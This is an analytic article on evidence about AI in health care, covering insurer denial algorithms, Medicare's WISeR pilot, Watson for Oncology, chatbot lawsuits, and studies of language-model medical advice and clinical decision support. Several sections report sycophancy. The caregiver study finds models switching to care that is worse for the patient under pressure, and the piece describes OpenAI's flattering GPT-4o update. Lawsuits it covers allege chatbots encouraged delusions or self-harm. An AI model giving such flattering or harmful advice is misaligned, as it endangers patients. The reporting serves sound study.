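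In the dispute over that defence, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for plans that promised decisions by clinicians, which is how the plaintiffs hope to measure their losses. A member could have overpaid without ever needing a nursing facility, so even a large award on this basis would be little evidence of how many patients the denials harmed.

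### Why reversed appeals don't give an error rate

The 90% error rate that news reports and social media posts often give for nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs, as Potter explains. They allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials, so their error rate would be unknown. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says that part of it appears to rest on figures for the whole market.

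The table shows four hypothetical insurers that each issue 1,000 denials. At each one, 50 patients appeal and 45 of them win.

| Wrong denials per 1,000 | Patients with wrong denials who appeal | Patients with correct denials who appeal | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 45 of 950 (4.7%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 90% |
| 900 | 45 of 900 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90% |
| 300 | 45 of 300 (15%) | 5 of 700 (0.7%) | 90% |
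| 100 | 45 of 100 (45%) | 5 of 900 (0.6%) | 90% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only if patients with good and bad cases are equally likely to appeal. Families and doctors are probably more likely to appeal when a refusal is plainly wrong, which would make the true error rate lower than 90%. But the patients who most need care may also be too ill, confused or isolated to appeal, which would raise the true error rate. A reversal also doesn't prove an error, because the patient may have sent in records the first reviewer never had.

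A random sample of denials avoids the problem because it includes cases that patients did not appeal. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reviewed such a sample for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered 15 large insurers and many kinds of care during one week in 2019, so the figure is not an estimate for nH Predict. It does show that the share of appeals that succeed can be far higher than the share of all denials that should have been approved. In 2023, Potter reports, patients appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

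High reversal rates still matter. The senators' letter cites a later finding by the inspector general that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the nursing facility denials that patients appealed. If an insurer reverses almost every denial that patients appeal, at least the reversed denials were poor decisions, and those patients waited for care that the insurer then agreed to cover.

### WISeR: a cost goal in a public contract

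Traditional Medicare, which pays doctors for each service, has seldom required them to get approval in advance. On 1 January 2026, a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) began requiring advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies review the requests, and the agency that runs Medicare invited them to use AI.

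The public payment terms reveal the goal. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, explains that a company can earn a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. On that wording, a company could earn as much when a doctor abandons a request after weeks of lost paperwork as when a useless operation is refused. Paying companies a share of savings does have a rationale. Yaver (2026) acknowledges in a critical commentary, *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, that the usual arrangement also creates incentives, since doctors who earn a fee for each service have a reason to order more services.

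Two safeguards limit the incentive to refuse. A human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The second safeguard works only if patients appeal. If they appealed and won as often as Medicare Advantage members do, the companies would lose payment for about one denial in ten. That would barely discourage doubtful denials, although patients who are wrongly denied may well appeal more often than average.

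Problems appeared quickly. According to Hanson, the agency wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of government records that report delays, denials and harm to patients. Cohen's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, campaigns on digital rights and sued to obtain the records, so this summary is an advocate's, but the agency's letters support the complaints about delay. The records can't show whether AI caused the problems or whether any new approval system would have had them in its first months. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted along party lines in July to keep the pilot.

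Neprash and Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in *JAMA* in October. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the results for the first six months. Compared with other states, the use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and the use of other targeted services by about 20%. The use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data include patients who are not on Medicare, so the fall among patients affected by the pilot may have been larger.

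WISeR thus appears to do what its contracts pay for. The number of procedures is a process measure, so the fall could be good or bad for patients. Experts consider the targeted services to be of low value for most people, so many patients may have avoided an injection or operation that would not have helped them, but some would have benefited. Researchers would need to track pain, function and complications in the six states and elsewhere to find out how these patients fared.

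### Watson for Oncology and its hypothetical patients

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and its problems seem to have come more from its training than from anyone's wish to cut costs or sell a drug. The main evidence is a set of documents, not court records, that Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of STAT described in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018). In presentations from 2017, an IBM health executive attributed the system's poor advice to its training on a small number of "synthetic" cases. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had invented these patients and specified their treatment. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer.

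In the best-known example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab's label warned against its use in patients with serious bleeding. The cancer centre said it believed this was part of a test and not advice for a real patient, and the journalists did not report that the system had injured anyone. The evidence therefore supports describing the advice as unsafe, but not claiming that it harmed patients.

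Made-up cases used as training data tend to leave out the combinations of illnesses that make real decisions hard. They are also labelled with a specialist's preferred treatment and include no patient outcomes, so the software could at best learn to imitate a few experts at one wealthy hospital.

IBM and its customers often evaluated Watson by how often it agreed with local doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found 93% agreement for breast cancer at a hospital in Bengaluru, while STAT reported in 2017 that a Danish hospital dropped the system after finding about 33% agreement. Neither figure measures benefit, because Watson changed nothing when it agreed with the doctors, and only patient outcomes could show who was right when it disagreed.

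IBM gained from the sales, and some hospitals expected to gain prestige. One doctor in Florida told the company that the hospital had bought Watson for marketing and could not use it in most cases. An official investigation might not have revealed more about Watson's quality. The University of Texas System's auditors reviewed the contracts and payments for a separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, which had cost $62 million, but gave no opinion on whether the system worked.

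### Lawsuits over chatbots and mental health

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Their central claim, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits. No court has yet found that ChatGPT caused any of these harms.

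The private suits make the most direct allegations about goals. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which a California couple filed in 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old child, the parents allege that the company designed the product to maximise engagement and foster dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that the teenager broke the terms of use and got around the safeguards. The parents' allegation and OpenAI's count could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times in a long conversation and still give harmful replies at other points.

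OpenAI's admission in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is narrower. It said that the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew had used an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is evidence that OpenAI trained the model on approval, but not that it trained it on engagement. Courts can order OpenAI to produce its internal targets and records of the training signals, which could show whether engagement played a part. A settlement can keep that evidence from becoming public. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits over harm to young users, so no trial will establish what caused the harm in those cases.

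Even complete transcripts would not show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, though they can show that a particular reply was dangerous. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Some of them will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them, and their families may find the conversations afterwards. Others may be alive because a reply persuaded them to wait or to call someone, but they will seldom appear in court records.

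## Tests on written cases: what language models advise, and for whom

Researchers can test what a language model advises by writing a case, changing one detail and comparing the answers. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025) reports an example from Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor who edits a medical AI journal. In the case, a boy is short for his age and has low growth hormone levels with no clear cause. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when told to assess the case as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing the treatment when told to take the view of a health insurance representative.

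This is a single case, and GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself when Kohane repeated identical questions in another experiment. But *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) cites work by Yu and colleagues in which a model's assessment of risks and benefits also changed with the perspective it had to adopt. A human expert can argue either side too, but the company deploying a chatbot usually writes its role into instructions that patients never see. Neither role in Kohane's example is the patient's, and a specialist may favour a treatment that the boy and his family would rather avoid.

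In 2024 Kohane also chose 200 pairs of simulated patients and decided which patient in each pair should come first. The choices made by GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude matched his on most of the simple pairs, but much less often when both patients had urgent needs. Because he was the only expert, we can't tell whether a mismatch was a model's mistake or a difference of opinion that could also arise between doctors.

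### How VALUEPRISM infers priorities from choices

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with 25 physicians. It used VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed.

Each option has a label for how it affects four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public good fairly). In one psychiatric emergency, for example, holding the patient in hospital involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Promoting a value counts as +1, violating it as −1 and leaving it unaffected as 0. Subtracting the second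 option's numbers from the first's gives a difference *d* for each value. The team then finds the four weights *w* that best fit a model's or physician's choices across all 50 cases:

log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

A physician who consistently chooses the option that favours autonomy, however much this sacrifices other values, gets a high weight for autonomy. Finally, the team converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%, with each share proportional to e^(w/0.262), where w is the weight.

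This conversion makes modest preferences look large. If a model's shares are 40% for autonomy and 20% for beneficence, its weights for the two differ by 0.262 × ln 2, or about 0.18. In a dilemma where one option promotes autonomy, the other promotes beneficence and nothing else is at stake, the formula gives the model only a 55% chance of choosing autonomy, even though autonomy has twice the share.

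### Consistent models and divided physicians

The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Each answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of their votes. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. Their written explanations usually covered values on both sides but ended with the same recommendation each time.

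This comparison sets ten answers from one model against one answer from each of 25 people. A single physician who answered ten times might be just as consistent, and most patients would want that. The concern is that a million people who ask the same chatbot about a similar dilemma will nearly all get the same opinion, whereas patients who see different doctors encounter a range of opinions and can seek a second one.

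Most of these opinions resemble those of some physician. Chandak and colleagues found that eight of the 12 models fell within the distance from the physicians' pooled profile that covered 95% of individual physicians. Autonomy made up only 6.1–12.8% of the profiles of the other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro), compared with 43.7% of the pooled profile. However, the physicians' range is probably too wide. Each physician's profile is based on only 50 single choices, and for 14 of the 25 physicians the data were compatible with equal weights on all four values. This noise spreads the physicians' profiles out, making it easier for a model to fall among them.

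The labels are also open to dispute. When eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of labels. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all, not about the direction of the effect. With the new labels, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order for all four values. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less. VALUEPRISM is therefore better at identifying models whose choices differ from this panel's than at establishing which values a model's choices favour most.

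The panel was a convenience sample of US physicians, mainly from academic centres, and OpenAI paid for part of the research. No one on the panel answered as a patient, so a model could match the physicians perfectly and still give patients advice that conflicts with what they want.

### When patients state their preferences

Basu tested whether telling a chatbot what matters to a patient changes the advice of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The experiment used two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort, and added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was from 1 to 5.

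The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13–27% of the largest possible change. (The paper also gives 3–7%, apparently from dividing by the length of the scale twice.) The ratings moved in the expected direction in 62.5% of the relevant tests for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and 100% for DeepSeek-R1. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0, so the choice of model could matter more than what the patient said.

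This is a pilot, with two cases, one run of each and no clinician checking the ratings. Small changes in the ratings may also be correct, because a patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever their attitude to risk. The more useful result is that a sentence acknowledging the patient's values is poor evidence that those values affected the advice. When GPT-5.2 had to list the patient's values before answering, its ratings changed slightly less.

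### When a caregiver wants something worse for the patient

Parents and adult children often ask language models for advice on someone else's behalf. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested whether models still recommend care that suits the patient. They built 450 cases from clinical guidelines, divided equally between older adults, children and animals. A second model played a caregiver, who either asked neutral questions or kept requesting an option worse for the patient. For cases in which the model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate, the table shows how often it had given inappropriate advice by the fifth exchange.

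| Model | Neutral questions | Caregiver wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most models initially kept their advice when a caregiver requested the wrong care. Claude Sonnet 5 had switched to the requested care in 7.1% of cases by its first reply to the request and in 42.0% by its second. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's spit-up while still stating its objections. When caregivers pressed for the right care, error rates were close to those for neutral questions, so persistence alone does not explain the switching. Training on approval is a plausible cause because it rewards agreement, but the experiment did not test this.

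The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table, because another language model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the answers. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of the conversations about people. On matched conversations, a caregiver's preference raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points in the trainees' ratings, compared with 46.7 in GPT-6 Luna's. The test also stops at the first inappropriate answer, so any later correction by the model doesn't count.

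In 112 of the cases about older adults, the team compared the same request from the patient and from the patient's adult child. The request raised the rate of inappropriate advice by similar amounts, 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child. The two situations differ ethically, because patients may refuse treatment for reasons of their own, while a caregiver is supposed to represent what the patient wants or needs. When a caregiver pressed for worse care, fewer than one in five of the replies the team checked mentioned the patient's own preferences.

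Basu's results suggest that models respond too little to preferences, while Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that they respond too much. Both can be true because Basu varied the patient's values, which should influence a choice between reasonable options, whereas the caregivers in Mishra and colleagues' cases asked for care that guidelines rank as worse. In the children's cases, telling the models to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes reduced switching from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

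### NOHARM: potential harm in specialist advice

Harm can also come from advice that serves the right person but leaves something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions, 4,249 in all, for benefit and harm. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Severe errors could include recommending a dangerous drug (an error of commission) or leaving out a critical test (an error of omission).

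One case concerns a 68-year-old with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment with it. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and trying the drug again only where intensive care was available. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose more slowly, with preventive medicines, and its answer scored worse.

Twenty language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering gave answers that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the clinical tools having the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues point out that these percentages do not estimate how many patients would be harmed. The team chose cases with enough detail and clinical significance, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied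 it.

A hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model. But a patient without AI would normally still have a doctor, so doing nothing is too easy a comparison. In April 2026 the team made a better comparison by giving six cases each to 101 US generalist physicians. The physicians worked with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4 and with any tool they liked, in random order. Their written plans scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources.

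The physicians with GPT-5.4 still scored below many AI systems working alone. When they used it, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. They also had good ideas missing from its suggestions, and adding all of its suggestions to their plans would have produced higher scores than either achieved alone. But these scores come from the same expert lists, so they measure the quality of a plan on paper, and a longer plan may be harder for a real patient to follow.

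### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the general public on 7 January 2026. It then ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. Over the next few days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, barriers to care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

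The study became known for finding that ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers). All 64 answers concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. A separate set of 128 answers about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta contained no such errors. Pooling the two sets gives an error rate of 17% (33 of 192), so the headline rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

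ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of its answers to non-urgent cases, though it never sent these patients to an emergency department. In borderline cases, a comment from a friend or relative changed some of the advice, mostly within acceptable limits. The data showed no clear difference by race, but they were compatible with Black patients receiving insufficiently urgent advice from 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often than white patients.

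The results on suicide are harder to explain away. In one case, a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner for a crisis line appeared in all 16 runs without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 runs that added normal results. Across suicide scenarios, the banner appeared in only four of 14 versions. The answers still included advice for the patient who had thought about taking pills to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a crisis number.

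### How the answer format changed the error rate

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the headline rate depends partly on how Ramaswamy and colleagues posed the question. The original prompt required a single-letter answer and did not allow clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency versions, the rate of insufficiently urgent advice changed with the format.

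| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Insufficiently urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

When free-text answers to rewritten cases were counted as errors, it was because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which also served as judges, classed them as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high or the patient could not take one. Of all the free-text answers to rewritten cases, 60% made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to report or check. The test ended after one message, so it could not show what would happen next.

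The reference answers are also uncertain. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay treating these patients. A clinician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. That is one clinician's opinion, but it matters because most of the errors involved asthma.

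This criticism makes 51.6% a less reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in practice. It doesn't show that the product is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models. They also withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage, because the models scored slightly worse overall on the rewritten cases with free-text answers than with the original prompt. A conditional plan also protects a patient with ketoacidosis only if the patient follows it.

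*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions and found lower rates of advice that was not urgent enough: 4.7% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1. For high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, with only 50 answers per model. Because the questions differed from those in the ChatGPT Health test, the lower rates may reflect easier cases as well as better models.

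### When members of the public do the asking

In all these triage tests, researchers decided what to tell the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues let participants decide. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios, chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

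Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

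A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when the models received the full scenario. One reason is that people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

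The larger loss came afterwards: 69% of conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but no more than 34.5% of final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and users were little better than chance at picking out the right ones. A model that asks better questions could reduce the first loss, but reducing the second requires advice that makes clear which possibility matters most.

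Two cheaper tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, did not predict these failures. Models could score above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while their users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

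The experiment is strong evidence that these three models did not help people with these tasks in 2024. Later models may do better, especially if they ask more questions. But the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study also left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4 in 2026, so greater medical knowledge alone may not solve the problem. The participants were healthy volunteers paid £2.25 to act out a scenario. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to read a long answer.

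### From advice on paper to patient outcomes

Written cases are useful for isolating causes because researchers can change only the model's role, the caregiver's request or the answer format. The tests put no patient at risk and can be repeated after every update. A single dangerous reply to a realistic question shows that a system can fail in that way, and a developer can act on it immediately.

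Error rates on written cases are hard to translate into outcomes for patients. Suppose 1,000 people with an emergency consult a chatbot that tells 80% of them to go to hospital, and all of them follow its advice. If 700 would have gone without it, 100 more people go. If 900 would have gone, 100 fewer do. The chatbot's score on written cases is the same either way. Real people also don't always follow advice, and some who delay will recover anyway.

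The mix of cases also matters. Test writers include many emergencies because errors there are dangerous, but most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat are not in danger. A system that is too cautious with minor complaints could send far more people to unnecessary appointments than it saves from a missed emergency, and each appointment carries some cost and risk. Estimating the balance requires data on who uses the system, what they would otherwise have done and how they fare afterwards. A randomised trial with real patients is the most reliable source for the last two.

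## Randomised trials of decision support

Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, tested an AI assistant in two large studies in 2025. In one, physicians reviewing clinicians' notes found fewer errors when the clinicians had the assistant. In the other, a trial that followed patients for two weeks, treatment failed about as often with the assistant as without it. These results can both be right, for reasons that apply to many other trials of decision support.

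Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The assistant, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record. When a clinical officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the entry to OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions that reflect Kenyan guidelines, then shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinical officer must acknowledge but can then ignore.

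### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Once clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool, those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The published figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

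When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such random disagreement usually makes a difference between groups harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have created this one.

A more serious problem is that the panel judged clinicians' notes rather than the care they gave. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Suppose clinicians in both groups listen to a child's chest, but only those with the tool write it down, because a warning reminds them. The panel would then record more errors in the group without the tool, even though the children received the same examination.

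Penda's managers also made the warnings a target. They tracked how many of each clinician's visits ended with a red signal still showing, and told clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. This coaching may have improved care, since treatment errors had fallen by only 4% in the month before it began. But clinicians can also clear a red signal by adding words to a note. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes in place of physicians, it found 22% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, a larger effect than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference, because a language model had also been checking the notes during visits. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

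Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Seeking care elsewhere could also be a misleading sign of poor care. Patients who had received a medicine the panel considered inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

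### The trial of treatment failure

The randomised trial began four days after the study of notes ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. A panel of six family physicians registered in Kenya, also unaware of the groups, then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

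Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the unadjusted odds of failure were 8% higher with the tool. But in the main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because this interval includes 1, the trial did not show a difference in either direction.

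Adjustment can reverse a result. In a hypothetical network of two clinics, for example, one clinic has sicker patients, and the tool prevents a quarter of treatment failures at both.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

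This is confounding again, because clinicians with the tool see a larger share of the sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion. Statisticians call the reversal Simpson's paradox.

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their results, but differences between clinics are a likely cause. The clinic in Zimmerman supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group, while the clinic in Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares more similar groups. However, the 196 failures average about 12 per clinic and two per clinician, so the adjustment for differences between clinics relies on very few events.

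The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not 14 independent pieces of evidence, because the model behind them pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average.

### What a 14-day outcome with few events can detect

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect for a tool that only advises clinicians. With the precision the trial achieved, an estimated reduction in the odds of treatment failure had to be at least about 29% to be statistically significant. If the true reduction is 23%, about two in three trials with this precision would not find a statistically significant effect.

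Detecting a smaller effect would take far more patients. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would require about 32,000, under the trial's own assumptions about power and about similarity between patients of the same clinician. The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit or a large increase in failures is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit remains possible.

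The same caution applies to safety. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths during the study to it. In the main comparison, 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The confidence interval runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to a 94% increase. Agweyu and colleagues also acknowledge that the trial could not rule out rare harms. They considered extending it to measure serious events, but found that this could take more than 100,000 patients.

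Two weeks is also too short for some of the most important benefits of primary care to appear. A missed diagnosis of high blood pressure may lead to a stroke ten years later but seldom has any visible effect within 14 days. The trial looked for early signs of such benefits and found none. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

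### Why better notes need not change outcomes

The trial confirmed that clinicians with AI Consult write better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, their odds of a higher rating were 74% greater for the recorded diagnosis and 71% greater for the treatment plan. There are several reasons why better notes might not affect patients.

Clinicians' notes may improve without any change in care. The record system let clinicians copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, which could raise the rating of a treatment plan before anyone had acted on it. The trial mostly found little change in the specific decisions it measured. For instance, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever when they had the tool and 79% when they did not.

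Many primary care patients also have illnesses that go away without much treatment, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The two Penda studies illustrate how weak the link between clinical decisions and outcomes can be. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed in only about one visit in 50.

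Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, and better decisions could have prevented eight of these failures. A tool that prevents 13% of errors, including 13% of those that lead to these eight failures, would then prevent about one failure per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall from 20 to 19 per 1,000 would take about 900,000 patients on the trial's assumptions. A trial of 9,691 people could therefore fail to detect the effect on treatment failures, even if the tool reduced errors by as much as Korom and colleagues found.

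The control group may also have benefited from the tool. AI Consult had been in use at the same clinics until four days before the trial, so some clinicians in the control group had probably worked with it for weeks. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who had the tool during the trial learned from it, as the share of their visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. If some control clinicians retained similar lessons from their earlier use, the tool's effect would look smaller than it was.

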